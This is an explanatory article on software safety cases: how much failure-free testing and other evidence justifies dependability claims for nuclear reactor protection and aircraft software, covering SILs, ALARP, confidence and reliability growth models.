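# How much evidence is enough? Achieved and demonstrated dependability in safety cases

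## What is a safety case, and what do its terms mean?

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. British nuclear operators must produce one as a condition of their site licences, and the offshore and railway industries write them too. The operator relies on the case to run the plant safely, and a regulator may examine it before the plant starts up. Nobody can check every circumstance that a complicated system will meet, so the evidence can't prove that the system is safe, and somebody has to judge when there is enough.

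Computers make that judgement harder. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a British study group on nuclear safety, distinguishes achieving a dependable system from demonstrating that the system is dependable. Most of the terms used in discussing this are simple when applied to a particular system.

A computer that protects a nuclear reactor must trip the reactor when sensor readings leave the safe range, which means shutting it down and keeping it in a safe state. Engineers call each occasion when a trip is needed a demand. Demands are rare, so the system spends nearly all its time waiting for one. The protection system at Sizewell B, a power station on the east coast of England, runs on software and has a simpler hard-wired system as a backup.

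### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites, wants readers to be able to follow a safety case from its claims, through its arguments, to its evidence. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors issued in June 2026, defines a claim as an assertion that the operator can show to be true "with appropriate confidence". One of its examples is the claim that the reactor fuel stays intact, as a barrier to the release of radioactive material, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including any assumptions.

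For the protection system, the main claim might be that it will fail to trip the reactor on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Two smaller claims could support it: that the specification covers every plant condition in which the reactor needs to trip, and that the software does what the specification requires. Test logs and analyses of the code help to check the second claim. They don't help if the specification has left out a way for the reactor to go wrong, so the operator also needs a separate study of the reactor's possible faults. Engineers often build several lines of argument for the same claim, based on different evidence, and call them the legs of the case.

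*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) compares writing the argument down with the older method of following a standard. An assurance case is like a safety case, but can be about any property, including safety. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical software, but no explicit account of why meeting them makes the software good enough. The guidelines still have an impressive record. When Rushby wrote, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements that the software then carried out. But that record comes from past systems and methods, and it becomes less relevant as designs change.

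An explicit argument also exposes assumptions. Suppose, to adapt an example of Rushby's, that engineers show a piece of aircraft equipment to be safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. The conclusion that the equipment is safe follows only if it has no other mode of operation, and once that condition is written down, others can challenge it. Like this one, most steps in a safety case are what logicians call inductive, meaning that they give strong reasons for a conclusion without making it certain.

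A developer designs the system, and the operator owns the safety case. The operator is called the licensee in the nuclear industry and, more generally, the dutyholder. ONR allows contractors to do much of the work, but the operator must understand the result and remains legally responsible for it. In a new addition to its guide, ONR also expects operators to be open about any use of artificial intelligence in writing a case or doing its analysis.

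An independent assessor then reviews the case, so that one team's conflicts of interest or blinkered thinking do not decide the outcome. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that this review is limited because the assessor mostly looks at the same evidence as the first team, so a second opinion is different from a second leg of argument. Finally, the regulator's inspectors judge for themselves whether the case is adequate. They do not write it or prescribe its format.

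### Measuring dependability

Dependability is the degree to which a system delivers its service without unacceptable failures. It covers reliability, safety and availability, and the right way to quantify it depends on how people use the system.

For a system that acts only on demand, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that the system fails when it is required to act. The required pfd was 10⁻³, or one failure in a thousand demands, for the Sizewell B software system and 10⁻⁴ for its hard-wired backup. At one demand a year, a pfd of 10⁻³ means one missed trip in a thousand years on average. The figure covers only failures to trip the reactor and hold it in a safe state. A system that shut the reactor down unnecessarily every week could still meet the requirement, so the designers need a separate limit on unnecessary trips. Littlewood and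 colleagues treated such trips as a real but lesser safety issue.

A flight control computer works continuously throughout a flight, so engineers give its requirement as a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) gave the example of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flying. He also mentioned 10⁻¹² per hour for some railway applications. Availability is a third kind of measure, and the planners of one American air traffic control system wanted no more than three seconds of expected downtime a year.

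Many industries sort such requirements into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SILs) of the international standard IEC 61508. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. A level applies to a particular safety function, such as tripping the reactor.

| Level | Function needed once a year or less: probability of failure on demand | Function needed more often, or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
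|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns roughly match for a function that faces one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so if such a function fails on one demand in ten, it fails about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, close to the upper limit for SIL 1 in the right-hand column. The Sizewell B software requirement falls on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The aircraft figure is at the strictest edge of SIL 4, and the railway figure is off the scale, a thousand times stricter than that edge.

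Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, observed that in practice engineers use a SIL to express both the failure probability they think a system has and how sure they are about it, and that they seem to expect better evidence at higher levels. Failure probability and confidence are separate quantities, and much of the difficulty in judging a safety case comes from confusing them.

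### Why "systematic" failures still need probabilities

An old objection to putting any of these numbers on software is that software does not wear out, unlike a pump, which may fail today in conditions it coped with yesterday. A program that mishandles a particular input will mishandle it every time until somebody corrects the fault, and a program with no faults will never fail. Reliability engineers call failures caused by such faults systematic, to distinguish them from the random failures of hardware. Bloomfield and colleagues recalled that in the 1970s some software experts concluded from this that "reliability" was a meaningless word for a program.

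The objection describes the program correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. As Littlewood put it, "systematic" describes the fault mechanism, the way a fault turns into a failure. People who depend on the system care about the failure process, which is what happens as successive inputs arrive in real use. Nobody knows when the next input that triggers a fault will arrive, so nobody knows when the program will next fail.

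Some invented numbers may help. Suppose the protection software mishandles exactly two plant conditions. One of them accounts for 1 in 2,000 demands and the other for 1 in 5,000. The software is perfectly predictable on each, and its pfd is the chance that the next demand is one of the two:

pfd = 1/2,000 + 1/5,000 = 0.0007

In general, the pfd is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which the program fails. If an operator installs the same program at a plant where the first condition accounts for 1 in 100 demands, the pfd rises to 0.0102, almost fifteen times higher, even though the code is the same. A reliability figure therefore always applies to a system in a particular environment. Engineers call the mix of situations that a system encounters in use its operational profile.

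In practice, the engineers do not know which inputs cause failures either, because if they did, they would fix the faults. Littlewood and colleagues added a less familiar uncertainty about which inputs can occur. Designers leave out combinations of inputs that they believe are impossible, and many so-called software failures happen when one of those combinations occurs. Their example was the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed when software from Ariane 4 ran in launch conditions that its designers had never planned for. Even the basic premise that the same input always gives the same failure can be hard to observe, because some failures depend on exact timing or on what other programs are doing on the same computer.

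By 2007 Bloomfield and colleagues could describe this reply as the widely agreed view. It justifies using probability to describe software failure, but it doesn't provide a way to find the probability. The same dispute has come up again in computer security, where some people argue that probabilities make no sense when an attacker chooses the inputs on purpose. The reply works less well there, because an attacker who searches for a failing input changes how often it arrives.

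### Confidence

The uncertainty discussed so far is about the system and its surroundings, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "uncertainty-in-the-world". A claim such as "the pfd is below 10⁻³" fully accounts for it. But the claim itself may be false, for example because the tests were unrepresentative, the statistical model rested on a bad assumption, or the development team skipped steps in its own procedure. This is uncertainty about the assessment, which Bloomfield and colleagues argued the field had neglected.

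Confidence is the measure of it. An assessor's confidence in a claim is the probability that he or she gives to the claim being true, and doubt is whatever remains:

confidence = P(pfd < 10⁻³), doubt = 1 − confidence

When an assessor is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻³, the 10⁻³ is a limit on how likely the system is to fail on a demand, and the 99% is how strongly the assessor believes, given the evidence, that the pfd is below that limit. The remaining 1% is the assessor's doubt about the limit, not an expectation that the system will fail on one demand in a hundred.

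The pfd and the assessor's confidence also change for different reasons. Another month of successful tests doesn't change the pfd, because the software hasn't changed, but it gives the assessor more reason to believe the claim. A repair changes the pfd, usually for the better, but may leave the assessor less sure than before. Littlewood noted that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that the history before the repair gives no information about whether this has happened.

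Confidence in this sense is a degree of belief, which is the Bayesian reading of probability. Two competent assessors can reach different figures from the same evidence. More supporting evidence should raise both figures, but hardly ever to 100%. The exception is a system so small that engineers can test every possible input, and Bloomfield and colleagues thought such cases very rare.

### As low as reasonably practicable

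British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", rather than to a single level set for everyone. Specialists call the result ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer must take any further measure that would make the plant safer, unless the money, time or trouble required would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test dates from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*.

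*ALARP "at a glance"*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general regulator of workplace safety, illustrates the rule with two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly worth it. Between these extremes the rule favours safety, so an operator may have to adopt a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefits are worth. There is no formula for how much more, but the allowance grows with the risk.

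For nuclear sites, ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025) simplifies the test to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why should it not do it? At a reactor with a software protection system, for example, the operator might be able to add a separate hard-wired system. It must then do so or show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. ONR does not consider whether the operator can afford it. Where the industry has an accepted way of controlling a risk, following it is normally enough. Above a certain level, however, a risk is intolerable, and the regulator would not accept the plant's operation whatever the cost of improvement.

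The word "grossly" may be dropped, because in November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended legislation to replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, traced the idea to a 2011 judgment in which Britain's highest court called the stricter test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail is not a neutral source, since his law firm had proposed a nearly identical test to the taskforce.

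The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). The target for finishing the reforms was the end of 2027, if Parliament keeps pace, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). Some promised clarifications, including on definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late, according to a Centre for British Progress assessment reported in Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026).

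Under either test, the operator has to estimate how much risk a measure would remove, often before anyone has built it. Engineers can usually make a fair attempt at this for a thicker wall or a spare pump. Littlewood and colleagues warned that the estimate is problematic when the risk includes design faults, as it does with software. They also pointed out that ALARP applies to the risk but doesn't specify how sure anyone should be about it, and they proposed a companion rule, ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable".

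## How does achieving dependability differ from demonstrating it?

Making a system dependable and showing that it is dependable are different tasks, so ALARP leaves open how much evidence an operator must collect. Littlewood and colleagues asked separately how much work is enough for each task.

Achieving dependability means changing the system, for example by simplifying the design or correcting the specification, and ALARP provides a way to decide how much of this is enough. Because ALARP is a rule about reducing risk, it is little help in deciding whether to run more tests whose only effect would be to convince a sceptical assessor. Littlewood and colleagues called the question of how much evidence is enough "demonstration adequacy" and left it to the judgement of assessors, with some room for negotiation between operator and regulator.

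Both questions are hard to answer for software. Nobody knows exactly which development practices, or how much of each, will produce a program with a given pfd. Nor does anybody know how much evidence that the team followed those practices, and how much testing of the finished product, should convince an assessor. Littlewood and colleagues thought that confusion between the two questions was one reason safety cases for computers had caused so much trouble. Many standards listed development tasks and assurance tasks together without distinguishing them.

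### The four combinations

A system may or may not meet its dependability target, and its operator may or may not have good evidence that it does.

Ideally, a system meets its dependability target and has the evidence to show it. Some aircraft software has achieved both by running for many years in hundreds of aircraft without a failure. Achieving both before a system enters service is expensive, and the operator has to pay for evidence that does not improve the system itself. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) describes the licensing of Sizewell B as very costly, even though the target for its software was modest.

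If instead the system meets its target but nobody can show it, the operator pays for more tests, a backup system or a delay in opening the plant. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, noted that licensing delays can cost huge sums. The public may also face a higher risk if a regulator keeps out a good computer system, because computers can monitor a plant in more sophisticated ways than older equipment can.

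The opposite error, in which the safety case is convincing but the system falls short of its target, is more dangerous. It puts passengers or people who live near the plant at risk, though they had no part in writing or judging the case. In 2000, Littlewood gave the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of competent engineers getting this kind of judgement wrong. Some of these errors will happen even if everyone does the job properly. If assessors accept a hundred systems and are rightly 99% confident in each, they should expect about one to miss its target.

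When a system is neither dependable nor supported by good evidence, the right decision is to refuse it, and the developer or the customer loses the money already spent. The Controbloc P20, a French system intended for Sizewell B, grew so complex that the project collapsed at great cost before anyone had to refuse it. In an industry where a company can put a product into use without convincing anyone that it is dependable, the users bear the risk instead.

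An assessor sees only the evidence, so when the case is weak, they can't tell whether the system is good or bad. If they mistakenly accept a bad system, it may fail in service and investigators can find out why, but a good system that is rejected never runs, so nobody learns that it would have been fine.

### How software full of faults can be reliable

The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. In 2007 Littlewood estimated that commercial software had around 30 faults per thousand lines of code. At that rate Windows XP, with 35 million lines, had more than a million faults. Yet the time between Windows failures rose from about 300 hours in the 95 and 98 versions to about 3,000 hours, even as Windows became larger and more complex. Safety-critical software has fewer faults, but still many. A study for Britain's defence ministry estimated 1.4 safety-critical faults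 per thousand lines in the software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft.

Programs like these can work well because most faults rarely cause a failure. In 1984 E. N. Adams published an analysis of problem reports from nine IBM software products. He sorted the faults into eight classes by the average time a single fault would take to cause a failure. The table gives his figures for the first product, as Littlewood reproduced them. The last column is calculated from those figures and assumes that all the faults are still in the program.

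| Average time for one fault to show itself | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

The 5,000-year faults make up about a third of the total in all nine products, but in this one they cause fewer than one failure in a hundred. The few faults at the bottom of the table cause over 40% of the failures. (Littlewood's 2007 lecture says that more than 60% of Adams's faults were 5,000-year faults, but the table gives a figure that high only if one adds the 1,600-year class.)

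A program with a thousand faults, each causing a failure once in 5,000 years on average, would fail about once in five years. A program with one fault that causes a failure every 19 months on average would fail about three times as often. A year of realistic testing might well not show which is more reliable, because the first program has an 82% chance of running that long without a failure and the second has a 53% chance. Engineers can't work out a program's reliability from its faults because they don't know how many remain or how often each one causes a failure.

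It is impractical to find out whether a system is dependable by testing every possible input. Littlewood and colleagues imagined a system that reads 50 sensors, each on a 100-point scale. It has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and testing them at one per second would take more than 10⁹² years.

### What years of service can reveal

Long service can eventually provide the evidence that was missing at the start. Littlewood quoted estimates for aircraft and car software, both about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for each system, or one failure in ten million hours.

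These estimates are rough. Littlewood and Strigini cited an analysis of American aviation records that gave a rate of between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for aircraft systems whose failures had led the regulator to issue safety directives. The analyst warned that trustworthy data were extremely difficult to extract from the records.

The figure for cars is weaker. *On Wheels, Nuts and Software* (Ellims, 2004) assumes that vehicle defects cause 5% of British road deaths and injuries, and that software accounts for the same share of these as it does of vehicle recalls, which was 2% at most. That gives about 4 deaths and 300 injuries a year. Ellims called the 5% "a big if" and saw no evidence of that many deaths from software in practice. But investigators of fatal car accidents rarely consider software defects, as *A small taste of what we're up against* (Thomas, 2018) points out. The blog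 post *potentially deadly automotive software* lists many such defects, including steering failures and unintended acceleration, mostly from American recall notices. It attributes the small number of deaths from many of them to luck.

Even if 10⁻⁷ is right, nobody could have justified it by testing before the systems entered service. A little over five years of continuous testing without a failure would have given 99% confidence only that the failure rate was no higher than one per 10,000 hours, a thousand times worse than 10⁻⁷.

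The gap between achieving dependability and demonstrating it is wider for the failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour that aviation regulators expect of flight-critical systems. Littlewood did not think this target silly, because whole aircraft were achieving about 10⁻⁷ per hour with around a hundred critical systems on board, which implies 10⁻⁹ for each. But he thought it extremely difficult to achieve and even harder to assure in advance. The Airbus A320, an early airliner with computerised flight controls, had several accidents in its first years, though Airbus said none was directly due to software. The aircraft later established a low accident rate, but that evidence was not available when its first passengers boarded.

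Even competent engineers can be wrong about whether a system is dependable, so their judgement may not be enough to demonstrate that it is. In 2000 Littlewood accepted that the safety records of recent airliners had vindicated the people who vouched for them before they flew, but he pointed out that equally competent engineers had been wrong about Ariane 5. By 2007 he was making the same point about methods, arguing that a team that has produced reliable software can't assume its next program will be reliable too, even if it uses the same process.

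### When a check finds nothing

Bertolino and Strigini's *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* describes an obvious role for testing, finding bugs, and a less obvious one, evaluating reliability. The second role is easiest to see when the tests find no bugs.

Take some invented numbers. An assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a protection system has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and a 10% chance that it contains a serious fault that makes the pfd 10⁻². Averaged over both possibilities, the chance that it fails on the next demand is:

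0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻² = 0.00109

The engineers now run 500 realistic demands and the system handles every one. A system with the serious fault would pass all 500 only 0.7% of the time, compared with 95% for a system without it. This result reduces the assessor's 10% doubt to less than 0.1% and the averaged chance of failure to about 0.00011, a tenth of what it was, although the system's actual pfd has not changed.

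A reactor that is already running is exactly as likely to miss a trip after the clean tests as before them, even though the averaged figure, which should guide a decision, has fallen. It is fair to say that the tests reduced the risk if the reactor has not started up yet, because a bad result would have stopped it from doing so.

People can easily mistake this kind of spending for waste. When very few computers failed on 1 January 2000, news reports concluded that the huge effort to check and repair them for the date change had been unnecessary. Littlewood and Strigini objected that knowledge about dependability is always uncertain and that it is often worth paying to reduce that uncertainty.

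### When a test finds a fault

Suppose the system fails on the 400th demand, and the engineers find and repair the fault. The system is probably better than it was, but the 399 successes came from the program before the repair, and Littlewood argued that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do. A cautious assessor should therefore treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the demands it has handled since the repair. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the British nuclear industry applied this rule to any change in a program.

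For less critical software, engineers can rely on the trend instead. In one command and control system that Littlewood described, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after the 40th failure to 1,054 seconds after the 130th. The repairs were clearly helping overall, but this doesn't show that the latest repair was a good one.

We can estimate the risk of a repair using Adams's fault classes. Removing a 5,000-year fault prevents 0.0002 failures a year, but accidentally introducing a 19-month fault adds about 0.63 failures a year. The repair therefore does more harm than good on average unless the chance of introducing such a fault is below about 1 in 3,200.

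Difficulty in demonstrating dependability can also block changes that would improve a system. Littlewood and colleagues described this problem in the protection systems at Darlington, a Canadian nuclear station. The systems' design made it infeasible to show that a later software change would do no harm, so nobody could approve changes once the systems were in service. This had serious cost implications over their lifetime.

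### Does good practice serve both purposes?

The distinction between achieving dependability and demonstrating it may seem artificial, because good engineering can help with both. A simple design, for example, tends to have fewer faults and is also easier to check. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) accepted in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that most testing techniques serve both purposes to some degree.

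Frankl and colleagues used mathematical models to compare two approaches to testing. In debug testing, testers hunt for faults, for example by trying extreme inputs. In operational testing, they give the program the mix of inputs it will meet in real use and wait for failures. Frankl and colleagues judged each approach by how reliable the program would be after engineers had repaired whatever the tests found.

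Neither approach always produced the more reliable program. Debug testing could be better at finding failures and still leave a less reliable program if the faults it found would rarely have caused failures in use. It also provides no sound estimate of the resulting reliability, because the testers choose inputs without regard to how often each one occurs in practice. A developer who spends the whole budget on debug testing may therefore end up with an excellent program but very little evidence of its reliability to show an assessor.

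Achieving dependability and demonstrating it sometimes conflict. Littlewood and colleagues noted that some features that help designers can make verification harder. Littlewood and Strigini observed that designers in other branches of engineering have traditionally given up some freedom by keeping to structures they could show in advance to be safe. They thought much of the software industry had lost this restraint.

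Treating good practice as a single package also leaves unclear what a developer can claim after following it. IEC 61508 recommends stricter practices for higher safety integrity levels. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought this a reasonable way to aim for good results. But they found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still did not agree on what following those practices showed about the finished system's dependability.

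The objection is stronger against the rules that Littlewood and colleagues attached to the distinction. They left spending on dependability to ALARP and the amount of evidence to assessors' judgement, but a test can fall under both rules. They listed randomised testing among the activities that improve dependability and that an operator can cost for ALARP. Yet they discussed extra statistical testing of the Sizewell B software as a way to increase confidence in the same claim, and they could find no principle for deciding whether it was necessary. Nobody knows before a test runs whether it will lead to a repair or only add confidence, so an operator deciding whether to pay for it can reasonably count both possible benefits.

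## How much failure-free testing would demonstrate a given level?

An operator who tests a system only to gain confidence in it needs to know how many tests to run. A short calculation gives the number, assuming the system passes them all.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose engineers want to claim that a protection system's pfd is below some value p. They give the system n simulated demands and it handles every one. If its pfd were really p, it would handle any single demand with probability 1 − p. If the demands are independent, it would handle all n with probability:

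(1 − p)ⁿ

A system with a higher pfd would be even less likely to pass. For a confidence of C, the engineers therefore choose n so that this chance is no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / p, approximately

To demonstrate a pfd of p at 99% confidence, engineers need about 4.6/p demands without a failure, because −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. That is about 4,600 demands for a pfd of 10⁻³ and 46,000 for 10⁻⁴.

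The calculation gives the chance that a bad system would pass, but an assessor wants the chance that a system which has passed is bad. Working that out requires a prior, meaning the assessor's beliefs before the tests. If the assessor starts by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the resulting confidence is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, which is almost the same as before. For example, 99% confidence in 10⁻³ takes 4,602 demands instead of 4,603. An assessor with other evidence might start from a more favourable prior.

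The same reasoning applies to systems that run continuously. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program that processes many inputs a second, each with the same small chance of causing a failure. Such a program behaves almost as if it had a constant failure rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so engineers need −ln(1 − C)/λ failure-free hours to show with confidence C that the rate is no higher than λ.

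| Claim | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | Failure-free testing for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| pfd below 10⁻² | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| pfd below 10⁻³ | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| pfd below 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (53 years) |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |
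| Fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more testing, whereas demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much.

A system also needs a pfd well below the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. If its pfd is 0.0005, half the claimed limit of 10⁻³, it has only a 10% chance of getting through 4,600 demands without a failure. A system ten times better than the limit has a 63% chance, and one a hundred times better has a 95% chance.

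### One set of tests supports many claims

Littlewood pointed out in 2007 that the 4,602 failure-free demands that give 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 or lower also give 90% confidence in 0.0005 or lower and 50% confidence in 0.00015 or lower. They also give about 0.0005% confidence in a pfd of one in a billion or lower.

Any amount of failure-free testing therefore supports any claim at some level of confidence, so a claim is not very informative unless that level is stated. Littlewood asked his audience whether they would fly in an aircraft if the regulator were 0.1% confident that its flight control software met the 10⁻⁹ requirement.

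### How long will the system keep working?

A passenger or a plant manager may care less about the failure rate than about whether the system will get through the coming year without failing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) works out what we can infer about that from a failure-free test.

They imagined an assessor who starts with no idea of the failure rate and gives every possible rate the same weight. The assessor then sees the system run for t₀ hours without failing. High failure rates now look unlikely, because a system with a rate of λ has only an e^(−λt₀) chance of lasting that long. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all the rates, with their new weights, gives:

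P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 99% chance of lasting another 10 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Before giving a system an even chance of lasting another billion hours, this assessor would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

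The result depends on the prior, which Littlewood and Strigini admitted is rather unrealistic. They chose it partly because a more common prior for representing ignorance gives no usable prediction when the test has produced no failures. They also asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the assessor already gave it a 46% chance before the test began, so the test contributed almost nothing.

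### The 1993 papers and the limits of testing

Aviation's requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour prompted this work. The committee that wrote DO-178B, the previous edition of the aircraft software guidelines, had looked for ways to estimate the probability of software errors. It concluded that none gave results trustworthy to the level required, so it left such numbers out. Littlewood and Strigini thought the guidelines' advice on good practice fell far short of the assurance needed. They argued that even if a developer did achieve 10⁻⁹, nobody would know until the product had been used a great deal. Better statistics would not help, because there was too little evidence.

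Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and calculated how long a tester would wait on average to see it fail. The wait was 1.14 million years with one copy on test. Running ten thousand copies side by side would reduce it to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

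A tester can cover years of operation in a short time if the system receives inputs rarely in service but can process them quickly in a test. With one input a month in service and a tenth of a second per test, the average test time falls to 16 days. This doesn't work for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second in normal use. But a reactor protection system may face only one demand a year. If each simulated demand took ten minutes, 4,600 of them would take 32 days, so engineers could consider such a programme for Sizewell B.

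Later writers turned these arguments into a fixed limit, often saying that nobody can demonstrate a pfd better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 2011 that they had never said this. The 1993 paper did mention a British nuclear guideline against assuming a pfd better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, but this was an industry rule rather than their own result. What an assessor can demonstrate depends on the claim, the confidence, the system and the testing budget, and Littlewood and Strigini called it absurd to apply the same limits to every system.

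By 2011 faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini thought this made it more important to ask whether the test equipment itself was trustworthy. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, needed a pfd no higher than 10⁻⁹, a hundredth of the overall figure for Sizewell B. Demonstrating this with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion demands without a failure.

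### Can failures in testing count as evidence?

Most new programs do fail in testing, and it seems wasteful to ignore the data from before the last repair. Reliability growth models use that data. Engineers record how long the program runs before each failure, repair the fault and start the program again. They then fit a statistical model to the trend in those times to estimate the program's current reliability and predict how it will improve.

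Littlewood wrote in 2000 that no single model works for every program, but that engineers can compare each model's earlier predictions with what happened next and keep the models that did well. With realistic tests, this often gives accurate predictions for modest reliability targets. For higher targets, the returns diminish, as fuller figures for the command and control system mentioned earlier show:

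| Failures so far | Total test time (seconds) | Estimated average time to next failure (seconds) | Test time divided by time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70.5 |

Total test time grew almost twelvefold between the first row and the last, while the average time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less.

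Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to calculate what would happen if such a trend continued indefinitely. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If it kept falling at the same pace, the program would meet their target for a ten-hour flight after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The growth model reduces the testing time, but the time required is still far too long.

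Reliability growth models do not remove the need to treat repaired safety-critical software as new, because most of them either assume that every repair works or average the effects of bad repairs into the trend. A protection system that needs 4,600 failure-free demands and fails on the 4,500th must therefore restart the count after the repair.

### What the tests must be like

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote for engineers who hoped to take a product's operating record, look up the required number of hours and claim a safety integrity level. They warned that this generally won't work, because the record rarely meets the conditions the mathematics requires.

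One condition is that the tests match the operational profile, the mix of situations in real use. Suppose a simulator leaves out a type of demand that makes up 1 in 200 of the real ones, and the software fails on every demand of that type. Its pfd is then at least 0.005, five times a limit of 10⁻³, however many tests it passes.

Ladkin and Littlewood insisted that the two mixes must be identical, because a small difference can matter a great deal. For example, a particular combination of inputs can switch some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old application but sometimes occurs in the new one, the old record is misleading. The engineers may not even know all the inputs. The developer of one program assured its assessors that the program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but when the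 assessors switched on a jammer, it soon stopped working properly.

Testers must also notice every failure. The oracle is the person or program that judges each result. If the oracle misses half the failures at random, 4,600 clean tests support a pfd of 0.002 instead of 0.001. If the oracle relies on the same mistaken specification as the software, it can miss the same failure every time, and extra tests will not help.

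A long run of tests without failures can even make an assessor suspicious of the oracle. In an example Littlewood presented in 2007, an imaginary assessor's confidence in the claim fell from 99.6% to 66.8% after more than 17,000 tests without a failure. The lack of failures could mean that the system was very good or that the oracle was defective, and the assessor believed that a project with a bad oracle was more likely to have a bad system. Littlewood did not know whether real assessors hold beliefs like these, but he found it hard to rule out.

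The formula also assumes that the result of one test does not affect the next. Failures often cluster, for example because a failure corrupts the program's memory or because difficult inputs arrive together. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modelled this with two unknowns, the pfd and the probability that a failure is followed by another. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. At the opposite extreme, every test has the same result as the first, so the assessor learns no more from 100,000 passes than from one.

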